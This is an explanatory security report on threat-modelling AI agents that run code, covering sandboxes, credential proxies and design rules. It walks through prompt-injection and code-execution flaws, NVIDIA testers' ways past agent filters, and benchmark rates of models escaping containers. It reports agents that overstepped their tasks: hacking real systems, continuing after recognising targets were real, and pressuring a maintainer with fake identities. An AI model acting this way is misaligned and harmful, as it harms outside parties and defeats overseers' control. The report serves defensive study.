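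The assumption is reasonable because one published score has to apply to everyone who uses the software, and the analyst doesn't know which permissions each operator has given it. The ratings also describe damage to the vulnerable component, and an attacker who runs code in a process controls that process completely. It is a mistake, though, to read 9.8 as a measure of damage to the whole organisation.

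Leaks have the opposite problem. As with the ImageMagick file leak, the score is the same whether or not the exposed file holds a password. It is 7.5 for a leak that is easy to exploit over a network, or 6.5 if a user also has to act.

CVSS 4.0 makes it easier to see how far damage is expected to spread, because it replaces the single Scope rating with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems the attack affects. A network flaw that is easy to exploit and does high damage to the vulnerable system scores 9.3 if it harms no other systems, and 10.0 if it also does high damage to them.

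Cybersecurity Help's *Fedora EPEL 10.2 update for chromium* (2026) uses the newer version to rate two Chrome memory flaws as causing high damage to the vulnerable system and none beyond it. A reader can't tell from those ratings whether the attacker's code would be inside Chrome's sandbox, because the analyst decides where the "vulnerable system" ends. The newer version also can't show what a particular operator has left within the code's reach.

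### Broad access without code execution

An attacker with a valid password can just log in. If the photo service's administrator reuses a password stolen from another website, an attacker may be able to download every customer's pictures through the ordinary administration page. No software on the server has malfunctioned, and the attacker hasn't run any of their own code there.

Thieves often steal credentials through code execution, but they don't need it again to use what they stole. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a campaign called s1ngularity, in which malicious software packages searched developers' computers for login keys, cloud settings and access tokens. The thieves stored what they found in public repositories, where anyone who saw a working token could have used it without access to the developer's computer.

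An attacker can also gain access through server-side request forgery, which makes a server send a request for them. The photo service fetches pictures from links that customers submit, so an attacker could submit the internal address of the cloud provider's metadata service to request its temporary credentials. The metadata service would receive the request from the photo service's server and might answer it. The photo service's server would then be a confused deputy, as OpenAI's package server was.

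The attacker also has to see the reply. The photo service can't make a thumbnail from credentials, but the attacker can still read them if the service saves the original file for download or includes part of it in an error message. The operator can refuse links to internal addresses, but the check must also cover public links that redirect to one. Some metadata services also require a special type of request that a program wouldn't send when fetching an ordinary link.

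A file leak can be as serious as code execution if the file contains a credential. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained production credentials from a leaked file hours before they ran a command there. In the photo service, a leaked database password gives an attacker access to every customer record if the database accepts connections from the internet. If the database accepts connections only from the service's server, the attacker needs another way in, such as a request forgery that can reach the database.

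### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which isolates AI programming agents, shows how a credential can leak even when the isolation works. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine on the developer's computer or in the cloud. The agent needs keys for services such as OpenAI or GitHub, but Docker stores them outside the virtual machine, so code running inside can't read them.

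In Docker Sandboxes, a proxy on the host supplies the API keys. Faisal (2026) explains in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* that the agent sends its request with a placeholder where the key should be. The proxy is supposed to replace the placeholder with the real key only if the request is going to an approved destination. This should make code execution inside the virtual machine less valuable, since an attacker there could use the key for requests to approved destinations but couldn't copy it.

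Developers can also install third-party "kits", which are packaged configurations for an agent. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by the researcher who found the flaw, describes how a malicious kit could abuse a single approval given in good faith. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the key. On later runs, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞*, Docker checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not whether the destination had changed.

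An attacker could therefore publish a kit that sent requests to the real Anthropic service, wait for developers to approve it, and then release an update that redirected the requests to the attacker's server. The proxy would add the real key to those requests and forward them without requiring new approval. This could happen even if the virtual machine's isolation never failed, because the key was never inside it.

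The developer would have had trouble noticing this. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs didn't show that Docker had added a key to the request. An administrator would have seen only a connection that the rules allowed.

The flaw, which Endor Labs scored at 8.2, affected 13 services. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. What an attacker could do with a stolen key depended on the service. PCQuest (2026) mentions unexpected charges on AI accounts and, if a GitHub token had enough permissions, access to private source code. The researcher demonstrated the attack with a test key, and nobody has confirmed widespread use.

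Docker's fix makes the proxy check the destination for each credential and treat an approval without a destination as missing. This corrects the more general mistake of approving something once and then trusting it even after it changes. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends keeping secrets outside the sandbox, as Docker did. It also recommends asking the user every time an agent wants to do something that its isolation rules would otherwise block, and warns that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." However, developers who get frequent requests may start approving them without reading. Checking the destination automatically partly avoids this problem.

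An earlier flaw in the same product needed no escape either. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes how sandboxed code could use DNS lookups to bypass the list of permitted web destinations, the same gap that researchers found in Amazon's AgentCore. The flaw scored 5.7 on CVSS 4.0, with a high impact on confidentiality in the vulnerable system and no impact on other systems. If the leaked data included a working credential, those other systems could also be at risk.

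### When code execution is still a good guide

Code execution is neither necessary nor sufficient for broad access. An attacker can run code in a browser's renderer and get almost nothing, or obtain a developer's keys through Docker's proxy without escaping the virtual machine.

Treating code execution as broad access is still a good guide for most ordinary server software. Developers usually expect such software to run only their own code, so they give the process whatever permissions make it work. A web application can often read its own passwords and contact several internal systems. When a stranger on the internet can run code in such a process, an operator will usually lose less by assuming broad access than by spending days working out the exact limits. The assumption also makes sense when nobody has a reliable record of the machine's permissions and credentials.

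Treating code execution as equivalent to broad access is less useful for software built to contain hostile code, such as a renderer. There, the attacker's access depends on what the process is allowed to reach and whether the attacker can escape it. The equivalence is also a poor guide when a proxy, a login page or a signing key controls access, because an attacker can misuse any of these from outside.

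An operator who ranks flaws only by whether they allow code execution can fix them in the wrong order. The photo service's operator might first fix the flaw in the isolated resizing process and leave a file leak for next month. If that leak exposes the password to a database that accepts connections from anywhere, an attacker could take every customer's record in the meantime.

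## What changes when an AI agent may run code?

An AI agent with a shell can run code from the start, so the operator's main question changes from whether the agent can get into the system to what it can reach.

Coding agents often start with broad access because, as NVIDIA notes, they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. A developer's account can typically read the developer's login keys, change source code and contact internal systems, so the developer's agent starts with far more access than an attacker would gain by breaking into the photo service's isolated resizing process. The agent also has this access in every session, and software updates don't remove it.

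Harmful commands can come from an outsider who manipulates the agent or from the agent itself as it pursues a task. The kernel treats both the same way, but they require different precautions. Removing hostile text from the agent's input would stop the outsider, but it wouldn't stop the agent from running harmful commands on its own.

### Why a shell overrides a list of narrow tools

Suppose the photo service adds an agent to answer customers' messages and gives it four tools, which look up an order, resize a picture, send a reply and run a shell command. The first three each do one thing, and the operator can build checks into them. For example, the order tool might return only the orders of the customer who wrote in.

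If the shell runs under an account that can read the configuration file, that check is pointless, because the agent can take the database password from the file and read every order without using the order tool. Anyone who wants to know what the agent can do on that server needs to check only the shell's permissions, not all four entries on the list.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, advises developers against open-ended tools such as a shell or a tool that fetches any web address. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, written for Android developers, recommends a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that could "execute any shell command".

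Even a tool with a narrow-sounding name amounts to a shell if the agent can use it to choose code that some program will later run. NVIDIA gives the example of an agent that can write files but has no command-line tool. If the agent can change a file that another program runs, or a configuration file that determines what another program runs, it can still execute code.

| Tool | Ordinary use | When it amounts to a shell |
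|---|---|---|
| Write a file | Save a report | Another program runs the file or takes commands from it |
| Install a package | Add a library | The installer runs code from a package the agent chose or wrote |
| Run a project's tests | Check a change | The agent can edit the tests, which are programs themselves |
| Start an approved program | Convert a picture | The approved program can start other programs |

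In each case, the code runs with the permissions of the program that executes it, which may be broader than the agent's own. If the photo service's agent can edit a backup script that root runs every night, a file-writing tool is enough to let the agent run code with root's permissions at the next backup.

Package installation can spread code much further. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of its models put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installed packages to check them for malware. Installing this one ran its hidden code, which leaked the company's credentials.

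Restricting an agent's shell to certain commands is hard to do inside the application that runs the agent. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, guidance for software teams, says that limits on writing files belong in the operating system, because an agent can get around the application's limits by starting another program. For example, the application may approve a command to run the tests without checking what the tests do.

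A shell isn't always the most dangerous tool, however. In a virtual machine with no network connection, no credentials and no data except a copy of one picture, a shell can do little harm as long as the isolation holds. A tool that emails every customer could do far more harm, even though it doesn't let the agent run code of its choosing.

### When an outsider supplies the code

Some applications turn a user's question into a program and run it. PandasAI, an open-source library for the Python language, lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary English. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a flaw in this design, known as CVE-2024-12366, which the company's security testers found while reviewing an internal analytics tool:

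1. A user types a question, such as "Which are the top five countries by sales?"
2. The application sends the question to a language model.
3. The model writes Python code to find the answer.
4. The application runs the code in its own environment and shows the user the result.

The user's question influences the Python that the model writes, even though the user never types any code. A malicious user can word the question to change that code, which the application then runs with its own permissions. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) warns that anyone with access to the chat prompt might be able to run code.

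The designers had expected some of this, so the library filtered the model's code for dangerous operations before running it. But the filter allowed certain trusted libraries, and the testers could reach dangerous functions through the other libraries these had imported. Python's old restricted mode had the same weakness.

Fixing the problem one route at a time proved difficult. An outside researcher first reported an issue publicly in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released their first fixes in July. On 20 November, the maintainers confirmed that the original demonstration no longer worked. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them an updated demonstration that worked. CERT/CC issued the CVE number in February 2025, more than 21 months after the first report.

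The maintainers also added a component that uses a language model to check whether the code is safe, and an optional sandbox that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to find ways around the check and considers the sandbox the more reliable boundary. A container limits what the code can reach, so it can help even when every filter has missed the attack.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 and its technical impact as "total". Those ratings fit a version of the photo service where any customer can ask "How many pictures did I upload in March?" and the resulting code runs in a process that holds the database password, because one customer could then read everyone's records. The score fits less well on an analyst's laptop, where the flaw gives the analyst no new access if they are the only person asking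 questions and the only source of text the model reads.

In the PandasAI case, the attacker prompts the model directly. With coding agents, the more common worry is indirect prompt injection, where the attacker places text in something the agent reads while working for somebody else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could run an attacker's code when a user asked them to check untrusted software for security problems.

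Other researchers have found related flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, which covers a presentation at that security conference. Some of the flaws allowed remote code execution or credential theft. All three companies have released mitigations.

An outsider can also do damage with code that never leaves the agent's sandbox. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes research by the security company Trend Micro on the sandbox that ChatGPT uses to run Python. An injected instruction could start a background program there that would change the links in any document the user uploaded during the session. The program would stop when the sandbox reset, but by then the user might have downloaded an altered document and sent it to colleagues. No boundary would have failed, because documents had to pass in and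 out of the sandbox for the product to be useful.

An agent can also leak data through tools it is permitted to use. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that researchers showed an agent in an NVIDIA sandbox could leak keys and other secrets through approved services for sharing code and packages, without exploiting a conventional software flaw.

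### When the agent exceeds its task

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described a different problem, which arose without any outsider tampering with the agents' instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models worked on simulated networks. The agents also had real internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations.

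Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in about 21% of Mythos 5's runs (9 of 43), 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's (1 of 35) and none of the other models' 44. These rates are a rough guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub, so the runs weren't independent.

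In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, and none of the agents broke out of their sandboxes. They used a connection that AISI had given them for downloads, which also let them send messages to strangers.

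The set-up encouraged this behaviour to some extent. AISI had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber requests and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible within its intended limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* concludes that such agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", since a broad goal and real-world access can be enough.

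Anthropic's disclosure in July had already described more serious results. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In all six runs, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment.

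| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published the malicious package, then used a security company's stolen credentials to go further | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
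| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). The false statement in the prompt supports this view, since realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises. It explains less in the four Opus 4.7 runs, where the model correctly stated in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. Only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

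Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas AISI's figure is about one in 12. The gap is weak evidence of which organisation's tests were safer, because Anthropic looked for actual break-ins across many evaluations, while AISI also counted attempts, in a single difficult exercise where every agent had internet access. Neither figure estimates how often an agent doing ordinary office work would overstep.

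The agents in both cases did not need to escape because they already had internet access, which AISI had allowed deliberately and Anthropic by mistake. AISI's sandbox kept its agents away from the testers' own systems but did not protect anyone outside.

### How often can an agent get out of a container?

An agent without internet access, or with only a few files, might try to gain more access by breaking out of its sandbox. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, measured how often models can do this using SandboxEscapeBench, the container experiment described earlier. Each of its 18 tasks has a known weakness planted in a container's configuration, the software that manages containers, or the kernel. The model succeeds if it reads the secret file on the virtual machine outside the container.

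Security experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. The researchers ran each model five times on each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run. They later tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, with a limit of 100 million. The table gives success rates from the paper's detailed results.

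| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 84% |

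GPT-5 escaped in about half of its runs and never on the two hardest levels. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Both older models escaped every time on the easy tasks, which matter most in practice because they represent mistakes developers make when they configure tools in a hurry.

#### The figures for Opus 4.5

The paper gives three different overall figures for Opus 4.5. The main text has 49%, the detailed results have 52%, and a later comparison with Mythos Preview has 56%. All three are consistent with the same data:

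- The detailed results imply 44 successes. Out of the 90 planned runs, that is 49%.
- Six of the planned runs seem to be missing from those results. Out of the remaining 84, 44 successes is 52%.
- Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%.

The paper describes the last figure as the share of "samples", its word for runs, but the figure matches the share of tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 56% to 100%, and the share of successful runs rose from 49% to 84%. Comparing 49% with 100% would mix the two measures and overstate the improvement. The main text also says that Opus 4.5 never succeeded on level 5, but the detailed results show two successes in five runs of one task at that level.

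#### What the rates depend on

Mythos Preview could use 40 times as many tokens as the older models, and success generally rose with the number of tokens, so some of its improvement over Opus 4.5 may come from the larger budget. The budget can't explain its lead over three other new models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which had the same limit. They succeeded in 64% to 68% of runs, and none solved a level 4 task.

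The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 averaged 41% on level 3, but it succeeded in 14 of 15 runs on three of the tasks and in none of its runs on the other four. Retrying would help an attacker much less on those four than the average suggests. But five failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since the paper's 95% confidence interval for the success rate in that case runs from 0% to 43%.

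A failed run doesn't always mean the model lacked the skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, fewer than the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox stopped responding after the model damaged it. The researchers count these as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention and cut the agent off.

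In a separate test, the researchers told two models which weakness was present. Opus 4.5's success rate roughly doubled on the hard tasks, while GPT-5's hardly changed at the larger token budgets. An attacker who already knows how a company configures its containers might therefore succeed more often with some models than the main results suggest.

The rates apply only when a weakness exists and the agent tries to use it. Every flaw in the benchmark was already public, and the researchers had deliberately left it open. They also told the models to escape and gave them permission in the prompt. Nobody was monitoring the system or trying to stop them. The chance of an escape in real use is the chance that an agent tries, times the chance that the container has a suitable weakness, times the success rate.

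Suppose an agent tries to escape in 1% of sessions and 10% of containers have a weakness like those in the benchmark. With an 84% success rate, the chance of an escape is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.84, or about 0.08% per session. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would have about eight escapes a day. The first two numbers are invented, because the benchmark doesn't measure them. The tested agent was also fairly simple, with no web search or lasting memory, so a better-equipped one might succeed more often.

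### Footholds that nobody had the skill or time to use

Attackers don't follow up every foothold. Someone who gets code running in the photo service's container may not recognise a weakness in it, or may decide that a small company isn't worth an afternoon's work. A badly configured container could therefore go years without anyone exploiting the misconfiguration. The operator couldn't check whether this luck would last, but it made the average foothold less harmful than the usual rule about code execution implies.

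Many openings seem to go unused. OpenCVE listed known exploitation of the PandasAI flaw as "none" when CERT/CC published it, despite its severity of 9.8. *CVE-2024-12366 (GCVE-0-2024-12366)* (2025), an entry from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that the estimated probability of exploitation rose from about 0.4% in July 2025 to 5.9% in June 2026. Each estimate covers attacks on the flaw itself over the next 30 days, so these figures don't show how many intruders would give up after getting in.

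SandboxEscapeBench undermines the assumption that an attacker needs skill to escape from a container, at least for known weaknesses. An attacker who has never done it can use a model that exploits the common configuration mistakes nearly every time. Mythos Preview also solved tasks that would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

The assumption about time looks even weaker. Many of the original runs cost around $1 each. Suppose a professional charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour to examine a foothold, with a 10% chance of finding a way further in. At $50 per attempt, the attacker profits on average only if success is worth more than $500. If a $1 run has the same 10% chance, success only has to be worth more than $10. Attacking small companies that were never worth an expert's time could therefore become profitable. Runs with the 100-million-token limit can cost much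 more, so this applies mainly to the easier escapes.

Anthropic's incidents show the same thing outside a benchmark. Its models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults that any competent attacker could have exploited, and the two companies Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. The research model tried thousands of targets before it found one it could break into, a tedious search that software can do routinely. Ordinary scanning programs can also try thousands of addresses, but an agent can read what it finds and decide what to do next.

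The benchmark didn't include any previously unknown flaws, so it gives less reason to think that skill no longer matters for those. However, the agents that reached Hugging Face exploited one on the way, so this kind of work is possible for agents.

Attackers still have to avoid being noticed. At AISI, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a security alert about unusual outgoing traffic exposed the agent responsible. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

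## How should a threat model treat an AI agent that can run code?

A threat model describes who or what might harm a system, how they could do it, and which defences the operator relies on. For an agent that can run code, the operator can build one in five steps:

1. Assume that the code in the sandbox is hostile.
2. List everything that code can reach directly.
3. Add everything that each reachable service can reach.
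4. Remove or narrow the links the agent doesn't need.
5. Decide in advance which events will trigger a rebuild.

### Mapping the agent's reach

Suppose the photo service's developers use a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent runs in a container and has a token for all the company's code repositories, which are on a commercial hosting site. It downloads libraries through a package proxy that can contact any web address and also supplies the company's other machines. It also has a cloud key for uploading test pictures, but nobody limited the key, so it gives access to the whole cloud account, including backups of the customer database.

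Developers can assume that the code is hostile without thinking the agent is malicious. The assumption covers a malicious library, an injected instruction and an agent that oversteps its task, so the operator doesn't have to predict which will happen. Under this assumption, a prompt telling the agent to behave doesn't count as a limit. According to GitLab, one of the OpenAI agents noted in July that attacking outside systems was beyond its instructions, but continued.

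The direct list starts with the working folder, the two credentials and the three network destinations (the hosting site, the proxy and the cloud provider). It should also include nearby programs that accept the agent's commands or run its files. *Can Containers Contain AI Agents?* (2026), from the magazine of the cloud software company Nutanix, describes tests by the security firm Pillar Security. The agents never left their sandbox, but they could contact Docker Desktop, a program for managing containers, and used it to start a privileged container with access to the user's home folder.

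Next, the operator follows each link outwards. Anyone who can change the main repository can change the code on the production server, which holds the database password. The cloud key opens the backups directly. The proxy connects to the internet and to every machine that installs software from it. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in their package server's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had run the replacement, but any machine that requested the trusted image could have received it.

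The operator repeats this until the list stops growing, making the pessimistic assumption that an attacker can take over any service the agent can contact. The map will therefore include some systems that no attacker could enter, but the operator doesn't need to work out exactly which permissions could leak, which Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable in general. The map can still miss a link that nobody thought to list, such as the DNS lookups in Amazon's sandbox.

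In this example, code the agent runs can reach customers' data through the production code, the shared proxy or the cloud key. It can send data to an attacker through the proxy, which can contact any address. It can also use the hosting site or the cloud provider, because both serve many customers and the attacker could supply credentials for their own account. Anthropic's Cowork leaked files this way.

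The table applies four changes in order and keeps each one in place.

| Change | What the code can still reach | Routes to customers' data | Ways to send data to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All repositories and the servers that run their code, any web address, every machine that uses the proxy, the whole cloud account | 3 | 3 |
| The repository token can only propose changes to one repository | That repository, any web address, every machine that uses the proxy, the whole cloud account | 2 | 3 |
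| The agent gets its own proxy, which only downloads packages from two public registries | That repository, two registries, the whole cloud account | 1 | 2 |
| A new cloud key lasts one hour and opens only a folder of test pictures | That repository, two registries, the test folder | 0 | 2 |
| A service outside the sandbox adds the company's credentials to approved requests and rejects any others | That repository, two registries, the test folder | 0 | 0 |

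The first change removes a route to customers' data but doesn't block any route for sending data out, because an attacker's code can still log in to the hosting site with the attacker's token. An operator who stopped after the third change would protect the customers but leave the company's source code easy to steal.

The zeros hold only if somebody reviews each proposed change before it reaches the main repository or runs in automated tests with wider permissions, and if the new proxy and the credential service work as intended. The repository also mustn't contain passwords, which would add new links to the map. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, based on six months of tests by the company's security team, reports finding tokens in repositories and saved command histories.

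### Deciding when to rebuild

Operators should choose their triggers before an incident because a warning is easy to explain away while an agent is doing useful work. OpenAI's on-call staff explained one away in June, when they traced a network scan to a test and let it continue. For the photo service, triggers could include an unexpected administrator account, use of the agent's credentials from an unknown address, or any call to the proxy's administrative functions. GitLab also recommends alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, and repeated requests for packages that don't exist. These should stand out because a package proxy's normal traffic varies little.

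Operators also have reason to monitor an agent more closely when it is stuck. OpenAI reports that the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking in July, included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

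A rebuild should cover the credentials and the proxy as well as the container. The container is easy enough to replace without waiting for a trigger. NVIDIA suggests using a new sandbox for each task or replacing the sandbox on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. This also removes old code and secrets that an attacker could use.

The operator also needs a quick way to stop the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the language model.

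### Comparing the means of isolation

The map is accurate only if code can leave the sandbox solely through the links on the list. How safe it is to assume this depends on what separates the code from the host machine.

| Method | What must fail for code to get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the code | The filter, which has to miss only one harmful command | Blocks some useful work, and may need another model to check commands |
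| Container | The container's configuration or the host's kernel | Little extra computing |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | gVisor, then usually the host's kernel as well | Slower requests to the kernel, and some programs don't work |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hypervisor or the parts of the host's kernel that support it | A separate kernel and some memory for each sandbox |
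| Separate hardware | A network link or a service that the machine uses | Another machine to buy and maintain |

Filtering is the weakest option for a coding agent because ordinary development commands can run almost anything. NVIDIA's testers got past written instructions and models acting as judges by claiming to be administrators, or by asking for slightly more at each step. They also asked agents to install a package whose installer ran hostile code. A judge tends to approve such a request because installing packages is part of a coding agent's job. NVIDIA doesn't report how often these attacks succeeded. Filters are still useful for catching careless mistakes.

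Containers share the host's kernel, so they need few resources to run. But MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, considers their isolation generally weaker than that of virtual machines, because a kernel usually exposes more to attack than a hypervisor does. Marchand and colleagues found that capable models can also escape containers through common configuration mistakes, without needing a flaw in the kernel.

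gVisor puts another kernel between the container and the host, running as an ordinary program. When code in the container asks to open a file, gVisor receives the request and handles as much of it as possible itself. The host's kernel gets fewer and simpler requests, so an attacker has fewer of its functions to attack. NVIDIA prefers this to a fully shared kernel but warns that the protection may be weaker than full virtualisation.

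Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon, runs small virtual machines with very few simulated devices. An ordinary virtual machine may simulate a display, a sound card and other hardware, and the code for each can contain a flaw. Small virtual machines also start faster than traditional ones and use less processor time and memory, according to IDLab Discover's *Trusting your containers* (2023).

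NVIDIA notes that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model. If a virtual machine takes one second to start and the agent works for ten minutes, starting it adds less than 0.2% to the total time. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose a container over a virtual machine for most coding agents.

Separate hardware removes the shared kernel and hypervisor. Turner reports that the NCSC's isolation scale runs from no separation between an agent and other workloads to dedicated hardware. Containers fall in between because they separate workloads but leave them on one kernel. The NCSC advises operators to use several layers of isolation and test the configuration regularly, because an agent may find a mistake in it. For especially risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment with all tools downloaded beforehand.

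Stronger isolation can't compensate for careless permissions. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told Nutanix that a small virtual machine with production credentials and unrestricted network access could do more damage than a carefully limited container. In the photo service example, moving the agent to Firecracker would leave all three routes to customers' data open.

### Outgoing traffic and credentials

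The NCSC and NVIDIA both recommend blocking outgoing connections by default and permitting only those the task needs. If a fixed list is too crude, the NCSC suggests a service-aware proxy that can hold unusual requests for manual approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says the NCSC also wants operators to separate, where possible, the agent's execution environment, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs its model. This would make it harder for an agent that took over its execution environment to interfere with the other two.

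Blocking outgoing traffic slows an attacker down. When NVIDIA's testers couldn't open a direct connection from a sandbox, they had to send every instruction through the agent, keep it cooperative, get past filters on its replies and restart the session when it began refusing. In some cases they still got secrets out because the agent included them in its chat replies. The operator therefore has to treat the agent's replies as a way for data to leave, especially if strangers can talk to it.

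Credentials are safer outside the sandbox, because an agent with a shell can print its environment variables with one command. Developers commonly use these variables to pass passwords to a program without writing them to disk, which works reasonably well if the program runs only its owner's code. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate manager and issuing a short-lived token for each task, with only the permissions the task requires.

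An outside service can also add the credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox, as in the last row of the table. Code in the sandbox then can't copy the credential, but it can still misuse the service while the agent is running. If the service attaches an unrestricted cloud key to any request for the cloud provider, hostile code can delete the backups without seeing the key. The Docker Sandboxes flaw showed that the service must also check where each request is going.

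NVIDIA's tests also give a reason to check who can use the agent. The most common weakness NVIDIA found was an agent that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. For example, a colleague without access to the payroll system could reach it through an agent that had access. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and giving it no more permissions than the person making the request has.

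### Human approval and habituation

People who must approve an agent's risky actions may stop reading the requests if they get too many. NVIDIA calls this habituation, and its advice to ask for new approval each time can make the problem worse.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps because the user can spend longer on each one. A developer who gets 200 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each uses about 33 minutes in total. With only ten requests, the same time would allow more than three minutes for each. NVIDIA's approach lets the agent work freely inside its own folder, except on configuration files, and forbids the most dangerous actions even if the user approves them. The agent then asks only about unusual cases between those extremes.

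Some approval requests look harmless even to a careful reader. Nutanix describes a flaw in Cursor, an AI coding tool, that let an agent silently change a setting in Git, a program for tracking changes to code. The developer then approved a routine Git command, and the altered setting caused it to launch an attacker's program. The approval request showed the command but not the changed setting. A sandbox could have limited the damage because its restrictions also apply to any program the command starts.

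Human review has worked in other settings. *Cyber roundup*, from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, notes that the UK AI Security Institute's incident report credited human review with helping to limit the damage. In that incident, a maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. The maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution to a project they knew well, so they were better placed than a developer clicking through their own agent's requests. For the photo service, the best use of a person's attention is probably reviewing code before it reaches the main repository.

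### Three sets of design rules

In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

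Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published later that year, widens the last condition to cover changing things as well as communicating. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three abilities in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* gives clients similar advice, and counts modifying files, updating configurations and triggering actions in production systems as changes.

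At first, the photo service's agent has all three abilities under either rule, because it reads strangers' libraries, holds private source code and can contact any web address. After the last change in the table, the two rules give different results. The agent can no longer send the code to a stranger, so it no longer has all three abilities in Willison's trifecta. But it can still propose changes to the company's software, so it still needs supervision under Meta's rule, which the review of proposed changes could provide. Meta's rule suits a coding agent better because an attacker can do serious harm by altering software without stealing anything.

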